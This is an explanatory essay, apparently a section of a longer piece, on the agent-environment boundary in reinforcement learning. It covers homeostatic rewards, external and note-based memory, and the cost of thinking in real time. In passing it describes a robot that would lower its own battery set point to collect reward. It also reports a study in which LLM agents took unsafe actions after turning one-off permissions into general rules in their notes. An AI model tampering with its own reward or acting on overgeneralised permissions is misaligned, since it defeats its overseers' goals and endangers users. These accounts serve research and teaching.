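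In another experiment, the food was in boxes. In one version, it appeared only in the second half of a 20,000-step life. The best of 54,000 reward functions gave a hungry agent −0.01 when a box was half open and −0.05 otherwise. Agents with this reward practised opening empty boxes before the food arrived, so they could eat as soon as it did.

The largest gap came in 2010, when Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a bird hunting for worms at the ends of three corridors. The bird could see a worm only after reaching it, and whenever it ate one, another appeared at the end of a different corridor. The reward was a weighted sum of two terms. The first was 1 if the bird had just eaten and 0 otherwise. The second was 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation.

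| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-based | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None (random movement) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The bird planned as if its latest observation contained everything it needed to know, so it expected worms where it had found them before. When only eating was rewarded, it usually got stuck. The novelty term kept it searching all three corridors.

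If the search includes the fitness-based reward, the best reward can't do worse than that one. The experiments show that it can do far better when the learner has a short life or a faulty model. Singh and colleagues note that an agent with enough time, a stable environment and a reliable learning method could reach the fittest policy with a simple fitness-based reward. A good critic therefore has to suit the agent's weaknesses as well as its environment.

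Trying every reward function is practical only for tiny problems. Researchers have since evolved reward functions as small programs, and have also improved them by gradient ascent, which makes many small adjustments that each raise fitness. Others have derived the reward from the needs of a body instead of searching for it.

### Hunger and thirst as distances

Living things keep conditions such as temperature and blood sugar close to healthy values called set points, a process known as homeostasis. In homeostatic reinforcement learning, the reward for an outcome is how much closer it brings the body to its set points. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, define the remaining distance as the drive:

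D = (Σ |hᵢ\* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

reward = D before − D after

Here hᵢ is the current level of something the body regulates, hᵢ\* is its set point, and n and m are constants. If n and m are both 2, D is straight-line distance.

Suppose an animal is 3 units short of food and 4 units short of water. Its drive is √(3² + 4²) = 5. Eating 3 units of food reduces the drive to 4, for a reward of 1. Drinking 4 units of water instead reduces it to 3, for a reward of 2. If the animal weren't thirsty, the same meal would give a reward of 3. If it were neither hungry nor thirsty, the meal would take it 3 units past the set point, for a reward of −3.

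Keramati and Gutkin prove that maximising this reward is equivalent to keeping the body as close as possible to its set points, provided that the animal discounts the future. For a life divided into steps, with no end, the reason fits on one line:

Σ γᵗ(Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁) = D₀ − (1 − γ) Σ γᵗDₜ₊₁

The left side is the total discounted reward. The starting drive D₀ is fixed, so the animal can increase the total only by reducing the discounted sum of later drives. Without discounting, the rewards over any period add up to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end, so an animal that starved for a week and then ate its fill would earn the same total reward as one that ate every day.

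The critic also has to estimate the reward before the food is digested. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that it relies on taste and smell, so it can be wrong about the body even though it is part of the body. This would explain why animals like saccharine, which has no calories. It would also explain an experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a key for water in the mouth, but not for water delivered directly to the stomach.

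In *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) warn against taking "internal" and "external" too literally, since the boundary between an agent and its environment is often hard to define. They also describe how researchers have extended the method to neural networks, camera images and real robots. In one simulation, an agent learned to move its whole body because it needed to find food.

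### What happens when the body is injured?

Even with a body, the agent still has a Cartesian boundary around it. An injury fits this picture if it affects only the body. Mahajan, Dayan and Seymour (2026), in *Homeostasis after injury*, treat an injury as a hidden state of the internal environment, which the agent has to infer from unreliable signals. They chose these rewards by hand instead of calculating them from a drive:

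| Action | Injured | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Do something strenuous | −400 | 100 |
| Rest | 100 | −100 |
| Test the injured part | −4 | 0 |

If the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that it is injured, strenuous activity is worth −150 on average and resting is worth 0. Testing for an injury loses only 2 on average, and an agent that knew whether it was injured could then get 100 either way. The agent therefore has a reason to test a sore leg by putting weight on it, even though it hurts.

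Mahajan and colleagues then raised the penalty for testing an injury from 4 to 16 and let the agent wait instead, which gave weaker evidence. The agent preferred to wait. In simulations where the body had already healed, it believed it was injured for longer and more often rested unnecessarily. They propose this as one way pain could become chronic, although the evidence comes from a simple model, not from patients.

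An injury can also make it harder for the agent to look after itself, which *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) calls vulnerability. For example, a robot with a low battery might move more slowly and take longer to reach its charger. This still fits the diagram, because the body is just responding differently to the same decisions.

The agent-environment diagram cannot represent the agent's death. In one of Keramati and Gutkin's simulations, 100,000 agents started 30 units from a set point and moved one unit at a time for 1,500 trials. On average they settled at the set point, and none went more than 61 units from it. But these agents could recover from any state. If a distance of 50 had been fatal, at least one would have died, and the model has no way to represent an agent that stops choosing. The diagram also cannot represent brain injuries that damage the learner itself.

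### Drugs that reach the learner

Some effects of drugs fit the diagram too. Keramati, Durand and colleagues (2017), in *Cocaine Addiction as a Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning Disorder*, model cocaine as quickly reducing a deviation from a set point, while long-term use slowly moves the set point. In this model, all of the drug's effects occur in the internal environment. Suppose the body's natural level of some variable is 10 and the set point is 12. A dose that adds 2 closes the gap. If repeated use raises the set point to 30, the same dose leaves a gap of 18 and abstaining leaves a gap of 20. *The traps of adaptation* explains that models of this kind account for both tolerance and withdrawal. In simulations, Keramati and colleagues' theory reproduces escalating use and relapse, and experiments with rats confirmed some of its new predictions.

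*Addiction as a computational process gone awry* (2004) places the effect inside the learner. In temporal-difference learning, an agent compares what it receives with what it predicted, then adjusts its prediction by a fraction of the error. Normally the error shrinks to zero as the prediction improves. Dopamine is thought to carry this error signal in the brain, and the model assumes that a drug causes a dopamine surge that learning can't cancel. If the surge always leaves an error of at least 0.2 and the agent corrects a tenth of the error each time, every dose raises the drug's predicted value by at least 0.02, however high it already is. The agent takes the drug too often because of this fault in its learning, even if the reward from the critic is modest.

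A modeller could keep the boundary by treating the surge as an extra kind of percept and the faulty learning as the agent's fixed response to it. The modeller could also move the error signal into the internal environment, but then part of the learning would happen outside the agent. If every part of the brain that a drug can reach had to be moved, very little of the brain would be left in the agent.

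Some engineers want the body to influence learning directly. AlphaGalileo's *A Life-Inspired Framework for More Autonomous and Adaptive AI* describes a proposal to let a machine's internal state adjust how fast it learns and how much it explores. If a robot's program reads the motor temperature from a sensor and learns more cautiously when the motor is hot, the boundary holds, because the temperature is part of the history. But if the heat slows the processor directly, two robots with the same history may act differently.

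### Changing the critic

An organism can also change its own critic without directly changing the learner. *In defense of pleasure* (Sung and Small, 2025) argues that an unhealthy diet makes people less sensitive to the bodily signals that normally determine how rewarding food is. Their diet therefore changes how their critic responds later. The redrawn diagram can represent this if the state includes the critic's sensitivity.

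But representing the change doesn't give the agent a reason to avoid it. Suppose the warehouse robot's battery is at 40%, its set point is 80%, and its reward is the reduction in the gap between them. Recharging adds 4 percentage points per step for ten steps, which gives a total discounted reward of about 26 at a discount rate of 0.9. If the robot could lower the set point to 40%, it would close the gap immediately and get a reward of 40. A robot that maximised this reward would lower the set point instead of recharging.

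Drawing the critic outside the agent doesn't stop the agent from changing it, so the robot's engineers would have to protect the set point. Evolution may have favoured critics that are hard to tamper with, since an animal that could switch off its hunger would probably leave fewer descendants. The optimal-reward experiments can't test this idea, because each agent kept the same reward function for its whole life.

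## Can an agent keep its memory in the environment?

An agent's memory can be outside it, just as its body can. Suppose a sign at the start of an aisle shows the warehouse robot which way to turn at the junction at the far end. The sign points left or right with equal probability, and the robot can't see it from the junction. A program that chooses its actions from the present observation alone sees the same junction in both cases. If it turns left there with probability p, it turns the correct way with probability 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5, whatever p is.

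Now suppose the aisle has a lamp that the robot can switch on and off, and can see from anywhere in the aisle. The lamp stores one bit, and this policy always turns the correct way:

| Robot sees | Lamp | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Sign pointing left | On or off | Switch the lamp on and drive forward |
| Sign pointing right | On or off | Switch the lamp off and drive forward |
| Bare aisle | On or off | Leave the lamp alone and drive forward |
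| Junction | On | Turn left |
| Junction | Off | Turn right |

The program still has no memory of its own. It looks up each observation in a fixed table, but the lamp makes the observation at the junction depend on what the sign showed earlier. A designer who drew the agent's boundary around both the program and the lamp would describe the same machine as an agent with one bit of internal memory.

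### Adding a memory to the environment

The same method works for other tasks with partial observability. The designer gives the agent extra actions that write to a memory and includes the memory's contents in every observation. The computer scientist Michael Littman discussed a hypothetical agent of this kind in 1993. He also showed that finding the best memoryless policy, which uses only the latest observation, is NP-hard, so probably no method can find one quickly for every large task.

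*Learning Policies with External Memory* (Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling, 1999) tested whether ordinary learning methods could use such a memory, which it compared to writing a grocery list or leaving a book by the door. In its main task, a cart travels between a loading place and an unloading place but can't detect whether it is carrying anything. One bit of memory is enough to solve this task. Two learning methods found the shortest trip, 9 steps, in most of 50 runs. A second version of the task added another loading place that led to a penalty. One method then failed to learn a good policy because it assigned equal blame to every choice on the trip. The other assigned more of the blame to unusual choices and still came close to the best policy.

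The designer also has to decide how the agent writes to memory. If each write action changes one bit, a robot with four movements and eight bits has 4 + 8 = 12 actions, but it uses a step for every change. If the robot chooses a movement and the entire contents of the memory together, writing takes no extra steps, but the robot has 4 × 2⁸ = 1,024 actions to learn about.

In *The act of remembering*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) generalized the construction. Their external memory consists of a set of possible contents, a set of write actions, a rule for the starting contents and a rule for updating them. At each step the agent receives the task's observation o and the memory's contents m, and responds with an ordinary action a and a write action w. They prove that the task and the memory together still form a partially observable Markov decision process, so the Cartesian boundary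 remains intact, with the memory on the environment's side.

Adding a memory can't make the best memoryless policy worse, because the agent can ignore it. If the memory can summarise the history well enough, the best memoryless policy does as well as any policy that uses the whole history. Without a memory, it can do arbitrarily worse.

The agent still needs a little internal memory. A commenter on the LessWrong post *How to disentangle the past and the future* points out that if reading is a separate action, the agent must remember what it has read until it acts on it. Even in the aisle example, the program has to store the current observation while it looks up what to do.

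### Why is the memory hard to learn to use?

The table for the aisle is easy to write down but harder to discover, because the lamp carries no information until the robot sets it consistently, and setting it earns no reward until the robot responds to it correctly.

The agent can also write something false. Toro Icarte and colleagues use a small grid in which the agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a cookie. Until the agent presses a button, a force sends nine out of ten upward moves downward. The agent can't see whether the force is on, but one bit of memory could record it. However, the agent has learned to value observations marked "force off" highly because they tend to come shortly before the cookie. It can reach such an observation by writing "force off" without pressing the button, although nothing in the grid has improved.

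A second example shows that a memory can mislead even an agent that records only what happened. The agent must perform actions 1, 2 and 3 in order to get a reward of 1. All observations look the same, and the memory holds the last action the agent chose to save. The best policy is to perform and save action 1, perform and save action 2, and then perform action 3.

Many learning methods estimate an action's value from its immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever the agent observes next. Performing action 3 when the memory holds "2" is worth 1. With a discount rate of 0.9, any action that puts "2" in the memory therefore seems worth 0.9. Starting with action 2 does this in one step, while starting with action 1 takes two steps and is worth only 0.9² = 0.81. So the learner switches to starting with action 2, which earns nothing. In the experiment, Q-learning, a standard method,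 kept jumping between the best policy and one that earned zero.

Larger memories and estimates that look more steps ahead both reduce this problem. Toro Icarte and colleagues also tested agents that could only choose whether to save their current observation, so they couldn't record an observation they never made. They compared these agents with an LSTM, a neural network with its own internal memory. In hallway navigation tasks, the LSTM did no better than random movement, while agents that could save up to six observations solved the tasks. In two other grid tasks, the restricted agents learned good policies in all 30 runs, while about half of the LSTM runs ended with poor ones.

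Even so, an agent with enough memory for the best policy is not guaranteed to find that policy. Toro Icarte and colleagues proved this for memories made of bits and observed it with one of their restricted memories.

### Traces as memory

A robot that drives through dust leaves tracks without any special write action. John Martin, Fraser Mince and colleagues study such traces in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*. They define an artifact as an observation that guarantees the agent made some other observation earlier. For example, a reader who finds the corner of a page folded down must have seen that page unfolded before.

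Their Artifact Reduction Theorem states that if a history contains an artifact, the agent can drop one earlier observation from it without losing any information about the next observation. Let H be the full history, H′ the shortened one, X the dropped observation and O the next observation. Mutual information, written I, measures how much one thing reveals about another, and it obeys the rule

I(O; H) = I(O; H′) + I(O; X | H′)

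The last term is the information X provides about O when H′ is already known. It is zero because the artifact is still in H′ and determines X. A history with several artifacts can lose one observation per artifact, as long as the artifacts refer to different observations. The proof assumes that the artifact also determines how many steps ago the earlier observation occurred, but a chalk cross on a shelf usually shows only that the robot has been there at some point.

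Martin and colleagues then tested whether visible paths let an agent manage with less memory. By memory they mean the number of weights that the agent can learn, not a record of events. Their agents searched for a goal on a 13 by 13 grid, where each cell had its own pattern of black and white specks. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 1 and returned the agent to the start, so the total reward is the number of times it reached the goal. The simplest agents were linear learners, which estimate an action's value as a weighted sum of the pixels they see. The averages over 30 runs were:

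| Weights per action | No path | Shortest path visible | Agent leaves a fading path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 184 | 6,467 | 250 |
| 64 | 1,921 | 6,969 | 2,029 |
| 256 | 6,842 | 9,697 | 7,599 |
| 400 | 6,434 | 9,272 | 7,639 |
| 576 | 7,784 | 9,514 | 8,085 |

With the shortest path visible, a learner with 16 weights per action reached the goal more than three times as often as one with 64 weights and no path. Part of the reason is that learners with fewer weights also saw less of their cell. The smallest learner saw only a 4 by 4 patch of pixels in the middle. About a tenth of the pixels were black, so a patch had fewer than two black pixels on average, and many cells must have looked alike without a path in view.

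Paths that didn't show the best route could help too. A misleading path headed towards the goal and then veered away. With this path, a linear learner with 400 weights still averaged 9,143, compared with 7,784 for one with 576 weights and no path. Random paths and geometric landmarks also helped in some cases. The agents therefore can't simply have been following the paths, and may have used them to tell places apart.

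The effect was less reliable elsewhere. With DQN, the neural-network learner from the Atari tests, a smaller network with the misleading path never beat a larger one without a path. DQN also failed to learn a good policy when the agent left its own fading path. It trains on stored past steps, and in this task the grid's appearance kept changing with the agent's recent movements.

The fading path is the closest test of memory in the everyday sense, because the agent makes the marks itself. The other paths and landmarks were there from the start, so they work more like signposts. With the fading path, only one comparison between a smaller learner and a larger one was statistically significant. In that comparison, a learner with 256 weights and the path beat one with 400 weights and no path. This was easier to achieve because the 400-weight learner happened to do worse than the 256-weight learner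 when neither had a path. Martin and colleagues also report weaker evidence at 400 weights, although that learner's average with the path was below the 7,784 that the 576-weight learner achieved without one. The experiments give good evidence that a helpful environment can make up for a small learner, but much less evidence that agents benefit from their own traces.

### When the environment changes the memory

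A memory in the environment is useful only if its contents stay as the agent left them. Someone may switch off the lamp or wipe away the chalk. Orseau and Ring, in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (2012), take this to the extreme by letting the environment supply the agent's entire memory at every step. The agent has unlimited computing power, and the environment can't touch its code. (In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring drop that protection as well.)

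An agent can detect some tampering with its log by checking the recorded actions. If the warehouse robot's log contains a left turn where its program would always turn right, something has altered the log. But suppose the environment lets the robot act for ten steps, erases the last five, changes the last observation that remains, and repeats this forever. After 1,000 steps the log contains only 500, yet every action in it is one the program would have chosen, so the robot cannot detect the missing steps.

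An agent with a reliable clock could tell that the log is too short. To hide the gap, the environment would have to fill it with invented steps, so it would have to predict what the agent would have done. Orseau and Ring argue that an environment can do this indefinitely to a reward-maximising agent like AIXI, because in some environments such an agent eventually stops exploring and becomes predictable.

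Orseau and Ring argue that a knowledge-seeking agent, which acts to rule out wrong hypotheses as quickly as possible, can be fooled only a limited number of times. If its actions were predictable, two hypotheses could agree about the response to every action it takes and disagree about the others, and it would never find out which was right. But this kind of agent is known to learn its environment eventually, so its actions can't stay predictable. Orseau and Ring give arguments for these claims rather than full proofs. They note that an environment might still create a convincing false history by transforming the real one, without predicting the agent's actions.

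An unreliable memory also changes which policies are optimal. When the agent has its true history, some deterministic policy is always at least as good as any random one. Orseau and Ring construct an environment where this fails:

1. For the first two steps, give no reward and set the agent's memory to the same contents each time.
2. Remember the action that the agent takes at the second step.
3. From the third step on, whenever the agent repeats that action, give no reward and reset the memory to those contents. Whenever it does anything else, give a reward of 1.

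A deterministic agent always does the same thing when its memory is the same, so it repeats the action forever and never gets a reward. An agent with two actions that tosses a coin gets a reward half the time. (Orseau and Ring give the random agent's average as 1 divided by the number of actions, but by their own rule it would be higher with more than two actions, since only one of them earns nothing.)

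An agent might do better by allowing for tampering, but it would have to judge how likely each environment is to have produced its present memory without knowing how many steps have passed. Orseau and Ring give earlier steps more weight. If the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the memory has probability 1/8 in an environment that produces it only at step 3, and probability 1 in an environment that produces it at every step.

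Including the agent's own actions leads to a regress. To plan its next action, the agent has to simulate what it will do after its memory changes. But the simulated agent doesn't know its past either, so it has to consider every earlier state it might have been in and what it would have done there. Orseau and Ring avoid this by treating all past sequences of actions of the same length as equally likely. They suspect there may be no uniquely correct way to assign these probabilities.

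### Language models that keep notes

Many agents built on language models now store part of their memory as text outside the model. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context, and the context may be cleared between sessions. The agent in *Is this machine playing?* (2026) therefore keeps its memory in text files that it reads and edits with tools. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026) describes tools that overwrite, add to or delete parts of a private working memory. These tools are write actions like those Littman imagined, except that the agent writes sentences instead of bits.

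Zhu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Lose the Thread*, also let the agent decide when to clear its own context. One tool edits a list of verified facts and a record of progress. The other erases everything except the original instructions, the question and these notes. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, improved with the two tools from 60.2% to 65.0% on GAIA, a set of questions that require multi-step research. On the first 150 questions of BrowseComp, a harder test of web searching, it improved from 22.7% to 30.7%.

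A weaker model, with seven billion parameters, lost 3.9 points on GAIA when it had four tools instead of two, because it couldn't reliably write commands for them. Training can help. An eight-billion-parameter model scored 20.4% with only instructions for the tools and 42.8% after training. Training also reduced how often it cleared its context, from 4.3 times per attempt to 0.21. Zhu and colleagues note that clearing the context removes the history an agent could use to correct an earlier mistake.

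Notes don't always help. In *Persistent Memory and Iterative Improvement in an LLM Agent for Chinese-Character Drawing* (2026), free-form notes raised the share of characters that an agent drew successfully on its first attempt by 4.6 percentage points, to 37.4%. But on the last 300 characters, its advantage over an agent without notes was not statistically significant. *REM* (2026) tested five coding models with stored information from earlier work. The three weaker models gained 1.0 to 4.1 points, while the two strongest did worse, with Claude Opus 4.8 falling from 47.5% to 39.4%. *REM* suggests that the stored information interrupted reasoning that would have found the fault anyway. Most of these results come from a single run per model, so the pattern is more informative than the exact figures.

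*Can an LLM dream?* (2026) measured how corrupting the material in an agent's memory affects its accuracy. The agent rewrote its memory each night, and its accuracy normally fell by 8 points overnight. It fell by 14 points when the researchers replaced 40% of the material with unrelated text, and by 21 points when they changed 40% of the details to plausible but wrong ones.

The agent often noticed the unrelated text. In one run it wrote 112 notes marking material as corrupted, although nobody had told it that this might happen. When the text had wrong details instead, it wrote only one such note. For questions whose answer appeared several times, with at least one copy intact, the agent answered 79% correctly when the other copies contained unrelated text, but only 40% when they contained wrong details. As in Orseau and Ring's theory, the most damaging changes are those that look like genuine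 memories.

Stored information can mislead an agent even when nobody is trying to deceive it. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Attacker Needed*, study agents that share stored information between users, where one user's information can contaminate another's results. For example, if one user wants all prices in euros and the agent saves this as a general rule, the next user may get prices in the wrong currency.

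An agent's notes can also mislead it. *The Memory Trap* (2026) tested agents that had taken notes during harmless sessions. Every model took more unsafe actions with its notes than without a memory. The rate of unsafe actions with notes ranged from about 5% for Claude Fable 5 to about 80% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Agents given full transcripts of the same sessions instead of notes took fewer unsafe actions in 57 of 58 comparisons, and the same number in the other.

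One likely reason is that the agents turned instructions for a particular situation into general rules. For instance, if a user says not to ask for confirmation before deleting some temporary files, the agent might write that this user never wants to confirm deletions. But broad wording can't be the whole explanation, because even narrowly worded notes led to unsafe actions 79% of the time, compared with 86% for the broadest.

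## What changes when thinking takes time and energy?

An agent that reads its notes before every action takes longer to act, but the standard agent-environment loop doesn't count this time. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (Schneider, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) presents the loop as a short program in which the world moves on only after the agent has chosen an action. So an agent that thinks for a second and one that thinks for a year face the same next state if they choose the same action.

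In their real-time version, the environment moves on at fixed intervals. If the agent has an action ready at the end of an interval, the environment applies it. Otherwise it applies a null action, meaning the agent did nothing. If the intervals are so long that the agent always finishes in time, the two loops are identical.

### When is it worth stopping to think?

Suppose the warehouse robot must choose which truck to take a parcel to. A correct choice is worth 10 if the robot makes it immediately, but loses value with every second of delay. A wrong choice is worth nothing. The robot has a 60% chance of being right if it chooses immediately and an 80% chance if it thinks for three seconds first.

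| Loss per second | Act at once | Think for three seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (frozen world) | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 0.8 × 10 = 8 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 0.8 × 8.5 = 6.8 |
| 1 | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 0.8 × 7 = 5.6 |

If the world stays frozen while the robot thinks, the robot should always think first. Thinking first and acting at once are equally good at a loss of about 0.83 per second, so at a loss of 1 per second the robot should act at once.

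In the late 1980s, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald built a theory on comparisons like this one. *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the decision minus the cost of the computing. Three seconds of thought improve the robot's decision by 8 − 6 = 2. At a loss of 1 per second, the robot loses 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 by thinking, so the value is −0.4. At a loss of 0.5 per second, it loses 1.2, so the value is 0.8. A computation that can't change the decision has no benefit, so the robot has no reason to think about which truck to choose if only one is still at the dock.

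Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, used this idea to decide which lines of play an Othello program should examine. Their program soundly beat a standard search method while examining significantly fewer positions, even though both evaluated positions the same way. It valued each computation as if it would have to move immediately afterwards. Russell and Wefald showed that this shortcut fails in general.

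### The best program instead of the best action

Working out the value of a computation also takes time. Suppose half of the parcels lose 1 per second and half lose 0.5, and the robot has to check the label to find out which kind it has. Here are the average values of three programs:

| Program | Check takes 0.1 seconds | Check takes 1 second |
|---|---|---|
| Always act at once | 6 | 6 |
| Always think for three seconds | 6.2 | 6.2 |
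| Check the label, then think only about the slower-losing parcels | 6.35 | 5.9 |

The robot should check the labels if its machine can read them quickly. When reading is slow, it does better to think about every parcel, even though thinking is the wrong choice for half of them.

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, therefore ask which program is best, not which action. They point out that a chess program may be sure to find the right move and yet take 10⁵⁰ times too long. Choosing the best computations before each move doesn't solve the problem either, because that choice is often harder than choosing the move. A bounded-optimal agent instead runs the program

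l\* = arg max(l) V(l, M, E)

where l ranges over the programs that the machine M can run, and V is how well a program does on that machine in the environment E. All the thinking about how to think can happen in advance, when the designer chooses the program.

Russell (2017), in *Defining Intelligence*, explains why a bounded-optimal program must exist. A machine with finite speed and memory can run only a finite number of programs, so at least one of them does as well as any other. Finding one is hard because there are more than 10²⁴⁰ possible programs of just 100 bytes. Russell and Subramanian construct bounded-optimal programs for a simple class of machines, using automated mail sorting as their example. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, remarks that even an approximate solution to the general problem would seem to solve AI in practice.

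Russell and Subramanian's model of bounded optimality keeps the Cartesian boundary but lets the world change while the agent thinks. The agent sends an action at every instant, which may be a null action while it is still thinking. A slow program does worse only because it sends more null actions.

### Computations as actions

One way to design a good program is to treat each computation as an action in a second, higher-level decision problem. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Selecting Computations*, trace the idea of choosing computations by their expected benefit to work by James Matheson and I. J. Good in 1968. In their own version, the state is the list of results so far. At each step the agent either runs another computation, which costs c, or stops and takes the option that looks best. The value of a rule for doing this is

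E[value of the chosen option − c × N]

where N is the number of computations.

Suppose the robot knows a route that works 70% of the time. It could also try a new route whose success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The robot can simulate the new route, but each run reduces its utility by 0.001. Before any simulation, the new route has an expected success rate of 1/2. One successful run raises this to 2/3, which is still below 0.7, so a single simulation can't change the robot's choice. A robot that considers only one simulation at a time therefore runs none.

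Two successful runs would raise the estimate to 3/4, which has probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. If the robot stops simulating after a failure, the plan gains 1/3 × 0.05 ≈ 0.017 on average, while the average deduction for simulating is 0.0015, so the plan is worth trying. Hay and colleagues prove that the one-at-a-time rule never continues when the best rule would stop, but it may stop too early. They also prove that in this kind of problem, where λ is the success rate of the known route, the best rule never runs more than λ(1 − λ)/c − 3 simulations, which is 207 here.

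Other problems have no such limit. Suppose the known route works half the time, while the new one works either one third or two thirds of the time, with equal probability. Whenever the simulated successes and failures are equal in number, the two possible rates are again equally likely, so if simulating was worthwhile at the start, it still is. The robot can therefore use more time and energy on the decision than the decision was worth. On average, though, the time and energy it uses are worth less than perfect information would be.

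In this framework, thinking affects the world only through its cost. *Learning to select computations* explicitly assumes that computations have no external effects. The framework also treats simulations as relevant however long they take, but in a real warehouse another robot might block the new route while they run.

### Acting while the world moves

In real-time reinforcement learning, the state changes while the agent chooses. Ramstedt and Pal (2019), in *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, give the agent exactly one time step to select an action. During that step, the environment responds to the action that the agent selected during the step before. If s is the state and a is this pending action, the next pair has probability

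P(s′, a′ | s, a) = p(s′ | s, a) · π(a′ | s, a)

The environment's factor p is the same as in the ordinary loop. The policy π depends on the old state s because the agent hasn't seen the new state s′ yet.

Suppose the robot is one step away from a wall. If the pending action is to drive forward, the robot will be touching the wall by the time its next action takes effect. If the pending action is to turn left, it will be facing along the aisle. Position alone no longer has the Markov property, because the same position can lead to different futures, so the state must also include the pending action. With 100 positions and five actions, the robot now has 500 states.

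Ramstedt and Pal prove that an agent acting in real time behaves exactly like an ordinary turn-based agent in this enlarged environment, which stores each new action for one step before using it. Mathematically, this is the same as a one-step delay in the robot's controls. The boundary remains because the designer has treated the agent's thinking time as part of the environment. The method works only if the delay is known, and it requires more states as the delay grows. With three pending actions, each position would need 5³ = 125 states.

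Learning remains difficult even with an enlarged state. Soft Actor-Critic, a leading method for controlling simulated robots at the time, did worse in the real-time environments. It had to learn from data that a new action has no effect until the next step. Ramstedt and Pal built this fact into their own method, which learned faster and earned more reward than Soft Actor-Critic in real time. In four of six tasks, their method also beat Soft Actor-Critic running in an environment that paused while the agent chose each action, possibly because it used a single network both to choose actions and to evaluate them.

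### Large, slow models

A modern neural network may take many time steps to choose one action. Riemer, Subbaraj and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference*, divide the reward that an agent loses in real time into three parts:

- Learning: the agent doesn't yet know the best actions.
- Inaction: the environment follows some default behaviour while the agent thinks.
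- Delay: each action responds to an old state.

Parallel computing can remove the loss from inaction. A Game Boy runs at about 60 frames per second, so a network that takes a tenth of a second to choose a button can act on only one frame in six. But if six copies start one frame apart, one finishes on every frame.

Each copy still responds to a screen that is six frames old. In the worst case, the loss per action from this delay is at least proportional to 1 − pᵏ, where k is the number of steps of delay and p is the probability of the most likely next state in the least predictable situation. With a delay of six steps, 1 − pᵏ is 0.06 if p is 0.99 and 0.47 if p is 0.9. It is zero if the game is fully predictable, because the network can compute where everything will be.

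The experiments mostly fit this theory. In Tetris, networks with a million or more parameters did no better than random play when a single copy ran, but staggered copies scored much higher, even at around a billion parameters. In the Atari game Krull, large networks beat human scores despite the delay. They had more trouble in Boxing, where the opponent moves unpredictably. The number of copies needed grew in proportion to the network's thinking time, and each copy had its own processor core, so staggering saves time by using more energy.

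Language models that reason in text before acting are slower still. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025) introduced AgileThinker, which combines quick reactions with longer planning and did better than either alone as the games became harder and faster. Schneider and colleagues argue that the model itself should learn when to stop thinking. They trained a model with four billion parameters to play Frogger and Snake, and measured time in tokens, the fragments of words that the model produces. The table shows how often it won a version of Frogger that it hadn't seen in training:

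| Training | 400 tokens per update | 200 | 100 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World waits for the agent | 49.2% | 8.0% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Fixed limit on thinking per action | 97.2% | 27.8% | 27.3% | 24.2% |
| Real time, with gradually rising pressure | 94.6% | 91.8% | 88.3% | 69.3% |

At 50 tokens per update, the model trained in a world that waited for it lost every game through inaction, for example because a car hit the frog while the model was still reasoning. The model with a fixed limit always acted in time but lost 75.8% of its games through bad moves. The model trained in real time lost 19.0% of its games through inaction and 11.7% through bad moves. It also received new observations while reasoning, so it could change its plan when a car approached.

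AgileThinker, running on the model trained in an environment that paused while it thought, earned 18% of the possible reward on unseen tasks, compared with 83% for real-time training. These results come from one small model in two simple games. The real-time training also began by allowing 1,600 tokens between environment updates and gradually shortened the interval, which is impossible in a physical warehouse because events there can't be slowed down.

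### Putting a price on each decision

Thinking uses energy as well as time. *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation* (Orenstein, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program that turns a solar panel towards the sun. Its computer uses some of the electricity the panel produces, so the reward should be the energy collected minus the energy used for computing.

Orenstein and colleagues tested the idea with Compute DQN, a version of DQN, which learns to play Atari games. Ordinary DQN makes 12 decisions per second of play. Compute DQN chooses both an action and how long to repeat it, so it can make 12, 6, 3 or 1.5 decisions per second. Each decision subtracts a penalty, c, from the agent's reward. They set c to the average reward per decision of a fully trained DQN, so an agent that matched DQN's score while making decisions at the same rate would have a net reward of zero.

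Compute DQN averaged 3.6 decisions per second, while DQN averaged about 3.4 times as many. Compute DQN still scored higher than DQN in 75% of 46 games. Its largest gain was 487%, in Amidar, and its largest loss was 30%, in Demon Attack. In Pong it decided more often just before the ball reached its paddle. In Breakout it decided more often as the ball sped up, and less often while the ball was trapped behind the wall of blocks.

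Both agents trained for 40 million decisions, so Compute DQN saw more of each game. This may have helped it, although the games where it saved the most computing were not generally those where its score improved the most. Orenstein and colleagues also varied the penalty for computing from a tenth of c to ten times c. As the penalty rose, the agent made fewer decisions, and its scores fell in Breakout and Asterix but hardly changed in Pong.

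The Atari games still paused for each decision, so this experiment tested a penalty for computing rather than a deadline. The penalty is compatible with the Cartesian boundary because it depends only on how often the agent decides. This can be calculated from the durations in the agent's actions, so the environment needs no other information about the agent's computation.

### The Heating Up game

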